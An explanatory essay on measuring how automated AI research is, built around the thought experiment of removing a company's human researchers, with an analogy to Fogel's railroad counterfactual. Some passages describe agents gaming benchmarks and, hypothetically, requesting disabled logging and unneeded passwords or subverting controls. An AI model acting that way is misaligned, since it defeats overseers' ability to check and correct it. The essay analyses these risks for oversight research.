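# How much AI research would slow down without its human researchers: a counterfactual measure and its limits

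## What AI research runs on: people, AI agents and computing power

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence use a thought experiment to measure how far AI research has been automated. They imagine that every researcher and engineer at a leading AI company stops work tomorrow while the company's AI systems carry on, and ask how much its progress would slow. The company has automated its own research if progress would hardly slow, but its AI systems are still tools if progress would stop, however many hours they run. Research here means AI R&D, the research and engineering by which an AI company makes its next systems more capable or cheaper to run.

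The thought experiment replaces an older question, which was when "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, would arrive. Forecasters used to ask this, but the term has come to mean too many things for anyone to put a date on it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". After its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the writer Dean Ball claimed that the model met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because it could not yet run a vending machine profitably. She proposed asking instead whether AI systems could maintain their own chips and power supply and go on making copies of themselves if every human dropped dead. Asking what would happen if the researchers at one company stopped work applies the same approach on a much smaller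 scale. In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, Cotra answered that progress would all but halt. Precise definitions matter more as the event gets closer. Cotra wrote in a later Planned Obsolescence post that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

### The people and their tasks

A company's technical staff are its researchers and engineers, as distinct from its managers, sales staff and outside contractors. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the technical staff's work between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments,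 try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, look for bugs and build datasets. In practice the roles overlap. The thought experiment does not remove the other people who raise money, hire staff and rent hardware.

Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate. From easiest to hardest, they are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing conclusions from them), and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark (a standard test with scored answers) for the last two.

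### One idea, from proposal to training run

Suppose that in late 2026 someone at the company suspects a language model would learn faster if it trained on easy text before hard text.

Someone has to decide which ideas to try, and that choice remains with people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on the company's use of its own Claude models, describes an explosion of new ideas and tools, far more than the staff can pursue. Some proposals now come from agents, which are AI systems that can run code, work for hours on a task and hand parts of it to other agents. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

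The next step is writing the code. An engineer explains the new training order, and an agent writes the program that sorts the text by difficulty and feeds it to the model. The engineer directs the agent and reviews its code. Agents do more of the work at this step than at any other, and at Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code that enters the codebase. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed changes for defects too. Someone must also write an evaluation, the test that will show whether the reordered training helped.

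Then the team trains two small models that differ only in the order of the text, and compares them. Agents can launch the runs, monitor them and fix them when they crash. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so agents may explain only part of the rise. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where researchers used to get help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Longer tasks still need human help. Over six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

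Suppose the easy-first model reaches the same accuracy with 3% less training. Agents can analyse the data and write up the comparison, but people decide whether the gain was luck, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and what to test next.

If they do, the company combines the idea with other improvements in the large training run that produces its next model. People decide whether to go ahead with the run, and agents help keep it going. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two to three days.

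Both companies sell the products they are describing, and outsiders can check very little of what they say. Still, their accounts agree that agents do much of the work on the two lower rungs of the workshop's ladder, under supervision, and a little on the third.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human working day. This ratio doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour. Its human working days include those of everyone in the research organisation, such as project managers, and not only technical staff.

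We could know exactly how much of the work people and agents each do and still not know how much research would slow without the people. As OpenAI describes the process, capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and a failure at any one of them can hold up the whole loop. If agents did nineteen of twenty steps and nobody did the other one, the easy-first idea would never reach the training run.

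### Chips, and the judgement to use them

Testing research ideas takes computing power, or "compute". Experiment compute is the compute a company uses for these tests, rather than for final training runs or for serving customers. These uses compete for the same chips. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The trade-off between internal research and serving outside customers came up in ten of the interviews. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would do better to use its best agents internally than to sell access to them.

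Researchers can move chips between projects quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model at the time. Over the following week, the number of processors allotted to one kind of training and experiment on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The number allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, because researchers had found other uses for the idle hardware. Without human researchers, the hardware would remain, but AI agents would have to find those uses.

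AI agents also need chips. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices the company charges outsiders, and the heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000. A company that replaced its staff with a much larger number of agents would need more compute to run them, and might well have to run fewer experiments to free it up.

With chips in short supply, AI research depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A researcher with good taste gets more out of the same processors because she wastes less computing time on experiments that were never going to work. Anthropic regards taste as an area where people keep an advantage for now, and has tried to measure the size of that advantage. Its staff picked out 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when the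 researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, won 64%.

Those figures overstate the models' ability, since the test uses only moments when the researcher's next move was a mistake. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more interesting. Even so, picking the next step in an investigation that a person has already set up is a small part of research taste, smaller than choosing which investigation to start.

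How much a company with only AI agents left would slow down depends partly on how much research taste matters. Anthropic argues that big ideas, such as the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between is mostly incremental: make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, agents with mediocre taste might keep up much of the pace. The contrary view, which Anthropic raises as a natural objection, is that choosing the problems matters most. In that case the agents would use the company's chips to run well-executed experiments that nobody needed. Anthropic admits that it is unclear whether present training methods can produce the judgement to choose problems well, and a test on next steps cannot settle that question.

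### Putting a rate of progress into numbers

Saying that a company has lost a quarter of its rate of progress requires a way to measure that rate. Single benchmarks are poor measures because models soon reach the top scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, therefore built an index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that combines nearly 40 benchmarks to put models on one scale. Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and places other models on the scale according to their results. Scores can still be translated into results on particular tests. Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence that 169 on the index corresponds to solving about 85% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath,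 a collection of difficult mathematics questions.

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. A newer Epoch AI estimate, using data as of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year. It comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 models that had set a record on release since September 2024. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for models without this ability rises by 6 points a year. The latest of the 13 record-setting models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was released in June 2026 and scored 162.5.

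Fitting a new line to only the last few models gives much steeper slopes. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's own estimates were 28.8 points a year after a break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 67.4 after a break at its successor, Opus 4.6. These slopes deserve little weight because they change so much with the choice of one model. In Epoch's data, Fable 5 lies within a point of the straight line.

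If progress of 14 points a year slowed by a quarter, it would fall to 10.5 points a year. The shortfall after twelve months would be 3.5 points, which is less than the width of the 90% interval Epoch AI gives for Fable 5's score alone (more than 6 points). The 14-point rate is for the frontier as a whole, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have taken turns in the lead. Any one company may move faster or slower.

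A company can also raise its score simply by training on more chips. Software progress is the part of the gain that comes from using a given amount of compute better, through improved training methods, data and model designs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* separates the two by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. It estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold each year, so a model that takes 600 units to train one year would take 100 the next. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every four and a half months.

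The two sources of progress, compute and software efficiency, multiply. A training run's effective compute is C × S, where C is the compute it uses and S is the efficiency of its software. If a company triples C in a year while S grows sixfold, its effective compute grows 18-fold. Toner and colleagues note that some AI companies track S directly by measuring how much compute it takes to bring a model's training error down to a fixed level.

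The result of the thought experiment depends on which of the two we count. Technical staff produce the software progress, using computing power for experiments, whereas the chips come from suppliers. A company that lost its researchers could still receive new chips. If its agents only repeated last year's training run at a larger scale, its score on the index would probably still rise.

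## What exactly is removed, and what counts as a slowdown

In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, Cotra used the thought experiment to define full automation of AI R&D. By her definition, the AI company in the lead on 31 December 2026 has fully automated its research if firing all its members of technical staff would reduce its "rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks" by less than 25%.

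A company at this milestone still has human researchers. Cotra pictures them setting broad goals that would take years of human labour, such as finding optimisation algorithms that learn from fewer examples, and handing these goals to thousands of agents. The agents then run dozens of experiments on hundreds of processors by themselves. The researchers still contribute something, but the company could lose them and keep more than three-quarters of its pace.

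Cotra calls 25% "a pretty arbitrary threshold", and in a Planned Obsolescence post later that year she acknowledges that much else in the definition could be more precise.

### The size of the loss

Let h be the human-removal loss, the share of the rate of progress that disappears when the people go and the AI systems stay:

h = 1 − (rate without people) / (rate with people and AI systems)

If progress stops when the people leave, h is 100%. It is zero if the pace doesn't change, and negative if the AI systems would go faster alone. Cotra's threshold is an h of less than 25%.

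Both rates cover the same period, so nobody can observe both for the same company. The slowdown is measured against what the company would have done with its staff, which may differ from what it did last year. If a company would have sped up to 20 points a year on the Epoch index with its staff but manages 15 without them, it has slowed by 25%, even if its rate the year before was also 15.

If the rate is 25% lower, each advance takes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as long. If "slowed by 25%" instead meant that each advance took 25% longer, the rate would fall by only 20%, and the test would be stricter. On an index that would otherwise rise by 15 points a year, the AI systems alone would have to produce a rise of more than 11.25 points a year.

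| Human-removal loss (h) | Points a year, where 15 is normal | Time needed for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 13 months |
| 25% | 11.25 | 16 months |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.5 | 10 years |
| 99% | 0.15 | 100 years |

A 10% threshold would require agents to replace nearly everything the staff contribute, including their judgement about which problems to work on. With a 50% threshold, a company could count as fully automated and still be, after a year, six months behind where it would have been with its staff, a delay no company in a close race would choose. With a 90% threshold, even agents that need a decade to make a year's progress would count as full automation. The time between these milestones depends on how quickly h drops. If h falls from 90% to 10% within a year, the choice of threshold matters little, but if that takes ten years, forecasters using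 different thresholds are forecasting different events.

Even a loss of 25% would be hard to see within a few months, because companies release models at irregular intervals and the steps between them vary in size. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 6 points in the 96 days between OpenAI's o1-mini, in September 2024, and its o1, in December, a pace of 23 points a year. Over the next 104 days, until Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best score rose by only 2 points. That pace, 7 points a year, was 70% slower, even though the human researchers were still working. OpenAI's o3 then added more than 2 points in 16 days.

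Longer windows make the estimate of growth more precise, but the improvement is slow. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the growth of the index at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18, based on nearly two years of models. If models are released at a steady rate and scatter around the trend line as before, halving the window makes the interval on the slope almost three times as wide. An uncertainty of 2.5 points either way over two years would become about 7 over one year and 20 over six months. Distinguishing growth of 15 points a year from 11.25 would therefore take about two years of data. This is the best case, since it uses every company's models, and any single company releases far fewer.

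### Who leaves and what stays

Cotra does not say how to pick the company in the lead. The company with the best model may not be the one whose research depends least on people, since a rival with a slightly weaker model might have handed more of its work to agents. A company that loses 25% of its pace is also three months behind where it would have been after a year, and rivals may have overtaken it by then. Its agents could then read the rivals' papers, study their released models and, at the very least, know which things are possible. This would make research easier, so the company's later progress would be greater than what its agents could achieve by themselves.

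Whether a company keeps getting ideas from its rivals depends on how the human researchers are removed. In the 2026 predictions, one company fires its staff and the rest of the industry continues as before. In the later Planned Obsolescence post, all humans are "magically prevented" from doing AI research or engineering, and giant teams of agents take their place. Read literally, the second version stops the researchers at every other company too. It also closes a loophole in the first version, where the company could hire other people and the people it fired could work for a competitor.

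Cotra also varies the group that leaves. Her definition covers all members of technical staff, but when she describes what would happen if a company tried this today, she considers firing only those working on AI R&D. If the wider group includes the engineers who maintain the company's products, security and computer clusters, firing it might cause an outage unrelated to research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, removes far fewer people in its Automated Coder milestone, which covers only software engineers. Researchers who choose experiments and interpret the results keep their jobs, so a company could slow down little under that test and still fail Cotra's.

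Managers are harder to classify. A research director who stays can decide which of the agents' results to believe and what the agents should work on next, which is most of what human researchers still do at the milestone as Cotra imagines it. If a company fires 2,000 people and keeps ten directors who set the goals, it may lose very little, and its small h would reflect the directors' work more than the agents'. A strict version of the test has to remove everyone who does this work, whatever their job title.

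Outside contractors pose a similar problem. Data labellers, who write and grade training examples, are not members of technical staff, so on the literal wording they stay. Keeping them seems reasonable if the question is whether a company needs its own researchers. But if the question is whether AI systems can do the research, contractors must be removed too, at least those who do more than supply raw examples. Otherwise, an agent with a budget could hire a firm of machine-learning engineers to replace the removed staff.

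Firing people also frees money. A company that spends $2 billion a year on technical staff and $10 billion on experiment compute could put all the saved pay into chips and run 20% more experiments, or many more agents. If it does, h measures what the company loses by spending a fixed budget differently. Otherwise, h measures the larger loss from removing the people and replacing them with nothing. In her forecasts about single tasks, such as organising a wedding, Cotra lets the AI system spend roughly what a person would cost, but she sets no budget for the company that has fired its staff.

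"Fired" suggests that everyone leaves on the same day. The agents would then inherit half-finished experiments whose purpose nobody had written down, and systems that wait for a human to approve each change. With a year's notice, the staff could write down what they know, build checks for the most common failures and train agents on records of past decisions. A sudden firing therefore tests how the company is organised as well as how good its AI systems are. A company could reduce its loss considerably by improving its documentation, even if its models stayed the same. The prepared handover is more informative for forecasting what AI systems can do, but it is also more expensive to try.

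The length of the window may matter more than any of this. In the first week, training jobs would keep running and no new model would come out, so the evidence would be compatible with any value of h. Cotra expects that present agents would get "catastrophically stuck" and that research would halt within weeks, but she doesn't rule out that tens of thousands of them, writing terrible code, would advance the frontier a little over several years. Over one year, both outcomes would look like a loss of about 100%.

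Over a decade the agents change. Suppose they start at 6 points a year and double their rate every year, because each model they build is a better researcher than the last. Against a company with staff that makes a steady 15 points a year, h is 60% in the first year, 20% in the second and negative in the third. But the company with staff would be building better agents too, and if it sped up just as much, h would stay at 60%. Mistakes might also pile up with nobody there to notice them, and the loss would then grow with time. A value of h is therefore ambiguous unless the period is given.

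### A training run with nobody present

Suppose the company fires its staff on the day a three-month training run begins. The code and data are ready, agents restart the jobs that crash, and the finished model scores 6 points more than its predecessor. The company has then progressed at 24 points a year over those three months instead of its usual 15, so the formula gives an h of −60%, which taken at face value means that firing everybody made research 60% faster.

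The 6 points came from work the staff did before they left, so they belong to the rate with people. One remedy is to start measuring only when the company has used up the ideas its staff left behind, but this could take a long time if they left good notes. It is better to date an improvement from when somebody finds it, regardless of when the model that contains it comes out. Companies that track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training error could do this if they test each improvement on small models when it first appears.

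The company's supply of chips creates a related difficulty, which remains after the old ideas run out. In the earlier example, a company's effective compute grew 18-fold in a year, threefold from more chips and sixfold from better software. If its benchmark score rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, the new chips account for log 3 / log 18, or 38%, of the year's gain. Agents that discovered nothing and only repeated the old recipe on more hardware would still deliver 5.7 of the usual 15 points. Measured on benchmarks, h would be 62%, even though research at the company had stopped completely.

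This makes Cotra's threshold more lenient than it looks. To keep 75% of the total gain on benchmarks, the agents in this example would need to supply only 60% of the software progress that researchers usually produce. These figures depend on how fast the company is adding chips. "Technical progress" might mean software progress alone, which would make the threshold stricter, but benchmark scores cannot by themselves separate software progress from the effect of added chips.

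### Higher scores without better models

Agents told to keep the scores rising might find easier ways than research. They could train on questions that resemble the test questions, adapt the model to the format of particular tests, or exploit errors in the grading. If scores kept rising by 15 points a year while the models became no more useful, h would be zero, and the company would meet Cotra's definition of full automation.

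People do some of this as well, and the inflation cancels out of the formula only if they inflate scores in the same proportion as the agents. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year with its staff, 13 of them from real improvement in its models, and its agents alone gain 12, 6 of them from real improvement. The loss is 20% when measured on the benchmarks, which passes, but 54% when measured on real improvement.

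Cotra's definition then depends on which benchmarks count as "relevant". A relevant benchmark could be one that outsiders write after the staff have left and keep secret from the agents. That would catch most of the tricks, but it requires people who can still write tests that are hard for the models and who aren't doing the company's research for it. Passing such tests might also not be enough. Toner and colleagues judged existing evidence, including benchmark evaluations, insufficient for measuring how far AI companies have automated their R&D.

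### The American economy without railroads

Economic historians have argued for decades over a counterfactual of the same design. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) asked what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads to carry farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South.

Historians had thought railroads indispensable, partly because they had taken most of the freight from boats. Fogel pointed out that a small difference in price would have been enough to cause that shift. A Chicago wheat shipper who makes nine cents a bushel will switch to rail to save two cents, since this raises his profit by 22%. Every other shipper will do the same, but the country as a whole saves only $3.3 million, in an economy of $12 billion. Similarly, the fact that agents write most of an AI company's code doesn't show how much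 slower the company would be if people had to write it, or how much the company still needs its people.

If wagons had been the only alternative to railroads, moving freight would have cost about 25 cents per ton-mile instead of less than a cent. Fogel estimated that this would have added $2.86 billion to the cost of moving 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat some 900 miles. Livestock and road upkeep would have raised the total loss to about $4 billion, more than a third of the national product. A loss of that size would have set the economy back two decades.

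But all the great markets of the Midwest stood on navigable water, and boats charged less per mile than trains did. Counting only freight rates, the country would have saved $38 million by giving up rail. Fogel then added the costs that the rates left out, such as lost cargo, reloading, public spending on canals and wagon trips to towns away from the water. The largest was the extra stock that eastern cities would have needed because boats were slow and the water routes closed for five months a year. These costs turned the saving into a loss of $70 million, or about 0.6% of the national product. Fogel rounded this to 1% and estimated that a loss of that size would have delayed the economy by about three months.

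Fogel made choices that Cotra leaves open. He assumed that the economy would adjust to life without rail without obstacles, which corresponds to a prepared handover. He also kept every shipment as it was in 1890, although farmers could have moved production closer to the cities, and he acknowledged that this overstated the loss. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, removed the technology itself from 1830 onwards and let canal builders respond. The two approaches differ because a country that loses its tracks in 1890 still has its cities where the railroads helped them grow.

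In a 1964 book, Fogel also allowed for new substitutes. Leunig (2010) recounts in *Social savings* that Fogel studied maps of the terrain and worked out that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building if there had been no railroads. Fogel had put the loss on local trips from farm to market at 2.1% of national product if the remotest land was no longer farmed. Adding the new canals and better roads reduced that loss to as little as 0.8%.

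Later economists doubted that the substitutes would have been so good. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) used farmland values in each county and the cheapest freight routes between counties to estimate the loss. Fogel thought the new canals would undo 30% of the loss on local trips, but they found that the canals would undo only 13% of the total loss and improved roads about 20%. They also estimated that the loss would have been 22% worse if boats had charged more without competition from trains. AI agents could run into the same problem if they had to take over a whole research staff's work, because they would compete with one another and with the experiments for the same chips.

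Donaldson and Hornbeck's total, 3.4% of the national product, is still close to Fogel's 2.7% for farm goods. Estimates grew much larger when economists counted more of the economy. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) studied manufacturing and allowed that factories might have been producing less than was worthwhile, in which case cheap transport brought a large gain by letting them expand. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, they concluded that productivity in 1890 would have been 28% lower without railroads. Much of this gain comes from growth in the national population, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. That part of the gain disappears if the population is the same with or without railroads.

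After sixty years of work on an economy that left good records, estimates of the loss from removing the railroads still range from about 1% to more than a quarter, depending on what is allowed to replace them and what counts as output. Fogel could use published freight rates for boats, but nobody has comparable prices for AI agents doing the work of research directors.

His figures also measure something different from h. He compared the level of national income in a single year, and a loss of 1% meant a one-time delay of three months. A company whose rate of progress is 25% lower is also three months behind after a year, but it falls another three months behind every year after that.

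Fogel wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, so he could overestimate the loss from removing them, because a small result would then be more convincing. Forecasters who wanted to show that a company had passed Cotra's threshold could likewise choose the harshest terms: a sudden firing, no managers, no contractors, no new ideas from rivals and no extra chips. If the company still lost less than 25% of its software progress, the milestone would be hard to dispute. A large loss on those terms would be much less conclusive, since better preparation might have avoided it.

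The railroad studies also suggest where to look for the loss. Another economic historian, Albert Fishlow, found that the main lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving from railroads, as Leunig notes, although they carried a large share of the traffic. They tended to run where there were already good canals. The most valuable lines were the ones that replaced long wagon trips. The equivalent in an AI company would be a loss that comes mostly from the few tasks agents do worst, even if the staff spend little time on them.

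## Milestones defined by removal: adequacy, parity, supremacy and the Automated Coder

The 25% threshold is one point on a scale that runs from 100% to below zero. In her later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three other points on this scale, adequacy, parity and supremacy, none of which requires choosing a number. Her definitions apply to any sector of the economy, and her first example is farming.

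### Tractors without farmers

If people stopped doing farm work tomorrow, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and nobody would bring in a harvest. The human-removal loss, h, is therefore 100% in farming, just as it was in the year 1000, when farms had much less machinery. Cotra believes h is, and always has been, 100% in every major sector. Adequacy is the point at which h first drops below 100%, because machines produce at least a little without people to operate them.

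Machines can be enormously valuable long before they are adequate. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machinery and work like medieval peasants. The corresponding quantity in AI research is the AI-removal loss, a, the share of the rate of progress that disappears when the AI systems go and the people stay:

a = 1 − (rate without AI systems) / (rate with people and AI systems)

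The two losses can add up to far more than 100%, since farmers and tractors depend on each other.

Parity is the point at which a first exceeds h, so that a sector would lose more without its machines than without its people. Supremacy is the point at which h first falls below zero, so that output would rise if the people left. The milestones must come in this order as long as the machines help the people who use them. Parity is impossible while h is still 100%, because a can't exceed 100%, and once h is negative, any positive a is larger.

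Farming could reach parity while still depending heavily on people. If yields without machinery were 5% of today's, driverless machinery that produced 6% by itself would have reached parity, but the population would starve if it gave up either the machinery or the farm workers. In a sector where machines already multiply output twentyfold, parity is only slightly beyond adequacy.

Adequacy is harder to define in AI research than on a farm. If we judged it by benchmark scores, agents that only repeated their company's last training run on more chips would count as adequate without doing any research, so the milestone makes sense only for software progress. Even then, it might pass unnoticed because, as Cotra points out, no company would bother to hand its research over to agents that could barely do it.

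### From the loss to the uplift

Forecasters usually express the contribution of AI systems as an uplift, the rate of progress with people and AI systems together divided by the rate with people alone. Set the company's full rate to 1. Without its AI systems the company keeps 1 − a of that rate, so

uplift = 1 / (1 − a)

A company that would lose 20% of its pace without AI has an uplift of 1.25. The uplift is 2 if it would lose half its pace and 10 if it would lose 90%. If AI has made research 50% faster, the company would lose a third of its pace without it.

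Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, call the same quantity the "AI R&D progress multiplier". If a company needs five weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5, which means a is 80%. They count only software progress and allow neither version of the company to add much computing power, which avoids the trouble with new chips.

A company with an uplift of 2 won't necessarily get twice as far in ten years, because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and a faster company reaches the hard ones sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's earlier timelines model left this out. In that model, a permanent uplift of 2 permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency. It is safer to read the uplift as a short-term comparison between two versions of a company that start from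 the same place.

AI systems alone progress at a rate of 1 − h and people alone at 1 − a, so the parity condition, a > h, holds exactly when AI systems alone are faster than people alone. One could therefore test for parity, in principle, by comparing the speed of a company of people with that of a company of agents, without measuring how fast the two would progress together. Cotra's 25% threshold does depend on that combined rate.

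The people in this race need a rule for what software they may use. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes parity as the point when the leading company would be better off firing its technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents. On a literal reading, this removes only the agents, so the researchers could still use chatbots and code completion. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adopts Cotra's milestone but limits the researchers to the AI of 2020, before such tools were in common use.

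The choice can decide whether a company has reached parity. For example, a company might progress at a rate of 100 with all its people and tools, 50 if its people lose only their agents, and 40 if they go back to the tools of 2020. If its agents alone progress at a rate of 45, the company has reached parity under Redwood Research's version, which compares that rate with 40, but not under Cotra's, which compares it with 50.

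Redwood Research also removes a different group, everyone at the leading company who can program or has done machine-learning research. This resolves most of the difficulty about research directors. It also removes a few people who do no research, such as a salesman who once learned to program, but their absence would hardly affect the result.

### Where the 25% threshold falls

Cotra describes her original definition of full automation, a loss of less than 25%, as "somewhat better than parity", but whether it is depends on a. A company that has just brought h down to 25% is past parity only if its a is above 25%, which means an uplift of more than about 1.33.

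The following companies all progress at 100 when people and AI systems work together.

| Company | People alone | AI systems alone | h | a | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents triple the pace | 33 | 76 | 24% | 67% | 3 |
| Chips limit the pace | 83 | 76 | 24% | 17% | 1.2 |
| People and agents badly need each other | 9 | 10 | 90% | 91% | 11 |

The company whose agents triple the pace fits Cotra's remark. It passes her 25% test, and it is well past parity because its agents alone are more than twice as fast as its people alone.

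The company limited by its chips also passes the 25% test, but it hasn't reached parity, because its people would still do better without the agents than the agents would without the people. A company could be in this position if the number of experiments its hardware can run limits its progress, and either its people or its agents alone could keep that hardware busy with sensible experiments. Under Cotra's original definition, its research would be fully automated, even though AI had made it only 20% faster.

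Such companies would probably be rare, because agents good enough to keep three-quarters of the pace by themselves would normally speed up the people they work with by more than a third. But this is a claim about how research works and doesn't follow from the definitions. A stricter threshold relies on it less. Redwood Research uses "full automation" for a loss of about 5%, and at that level an uplift of just over 1.05 would put the company past parity.

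At the company where people and agents depend heavily on each other, parity arrives while h is still 90%. Cotra does say that when parity first arrives, people would probably still be better at many important subtasks, and that losing them would be a substantial blow. At this company, the agents alone would work at only 10% of the combined rate. That figure would have to rise to 75% before the company met her 25% definition.

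She nevertheless thinks the two milestones will occur at similar times, and says in Planned Obsolescence that her predictions are too noisy to distinguish them. The milestones could be close together even for the third company, if its agents improved fast enough to close a 7.5-fold gap within about a year. If they improved slowly, a forecaster who announced parity would be describing a company in a very different position from one who announced full automation.

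### When people slow the work down

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. She argues that if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, computers playing alone would now do far better than teams of people and computers. A team can still draw against a computer if the person defers to the machine on every move, but the person then contributes nothing, so h would be zero on playing strength alone. It becomes negative only because feeding the person costs money and dealing with them takes time, which is why Cotra counts wins per dollar.

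She gives no match results to support this, but the history of chess shows that machines can pass parity long before people stop being useful to them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, including grandmasters with computers. People could still add something eight years after Kasparov's defeat. Chess programs have become much stronger since, and Cotra is probably right that a person now adds nothing, but the 2005 tournament is too old to show this. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas part of the work in research is deciding which results would count as a success.

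People who are free to do nothing can't reduce output just by being there. h can fall below zero only if their presence has some drawback, such as using money that could have bought chips, taking computing time for their own inferior experiments, or causing delay. Delay is the most interesting of these at an AI company, because the company may impose it on purpose.

Suppose a company's agents propose, run and interpret all its experiments. The remaining 200 members of technical staff read each proposal and approve it before it gets any chips. One round of experiments takes ten days, eight for the agents' work and two for approval. If the company fires the 200 reviewers, a round takes eight days and the company completes 25% more rounds in a year. If progress rises in proportion, h is −25%, and the company has reached supremacy.

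However, the reviewers had turned down a few proposals. One would have turned off logging of the agents' actions because it slowed training, and another would have given the agents passwords they didn't need. Neither refusal raised a benchmark score, so neither counts in the reviewers' favour when we calculate h.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI R&D as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by checking the agents' work for errors. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Firing the reviewers reduces the oversight the company achieves. It may also increase the oversight the company needs, since the agents now make more decisions in a day, and each decision may matter more if the models are improving faster.

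The gap may be narrower than the number of dismissals suggests. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept. Automated checks might also be better or cheaper than human ones. The company in the example could install such checks before the reviewers left and might catch the request for passwords just as reliably. But someone has to understand the results and be able to stop the work, and the thought experiment removes everyone with the technical knowledge to do that. Chan and colleagues also raise a concern about society as a whole: with very few researchers left, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with little to restrain them.

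Some of the value of oversight shows up in speed if the measurement window is long enough. A reviewer who spots a fault that would have ruined a three-month training run has saved the company three months. A measurement over several years would include that saving, but one over a few weeks would include only the two days she spent on the review. Harms that don't delay the next model never enter h, however long the window. For example, a company may release a model that helps people build weapons and still keep up its pace on benchmarks.

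Safety research is a related omission. The people who study whether a model behaves as intended are also technical staff. If they left and nobody replaced them, benchmark scores might rise faster, because their chips would be free for other experiments. Agents might take over this work, but Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. A company could therefore reach supremacy by Cotra's definition while its safety research lagged far behind.

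For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to track oversight separately from speed. Their proposed measures include how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, how often agents subvert the controls on them, and how many defects turn up in AI-produced work. They consider the measures most informative in combination. A company that gave AI systems more of its important decisions while finding more defects in their work would have reason to worry, even if its progress was speeding up.

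### The Automated Coder

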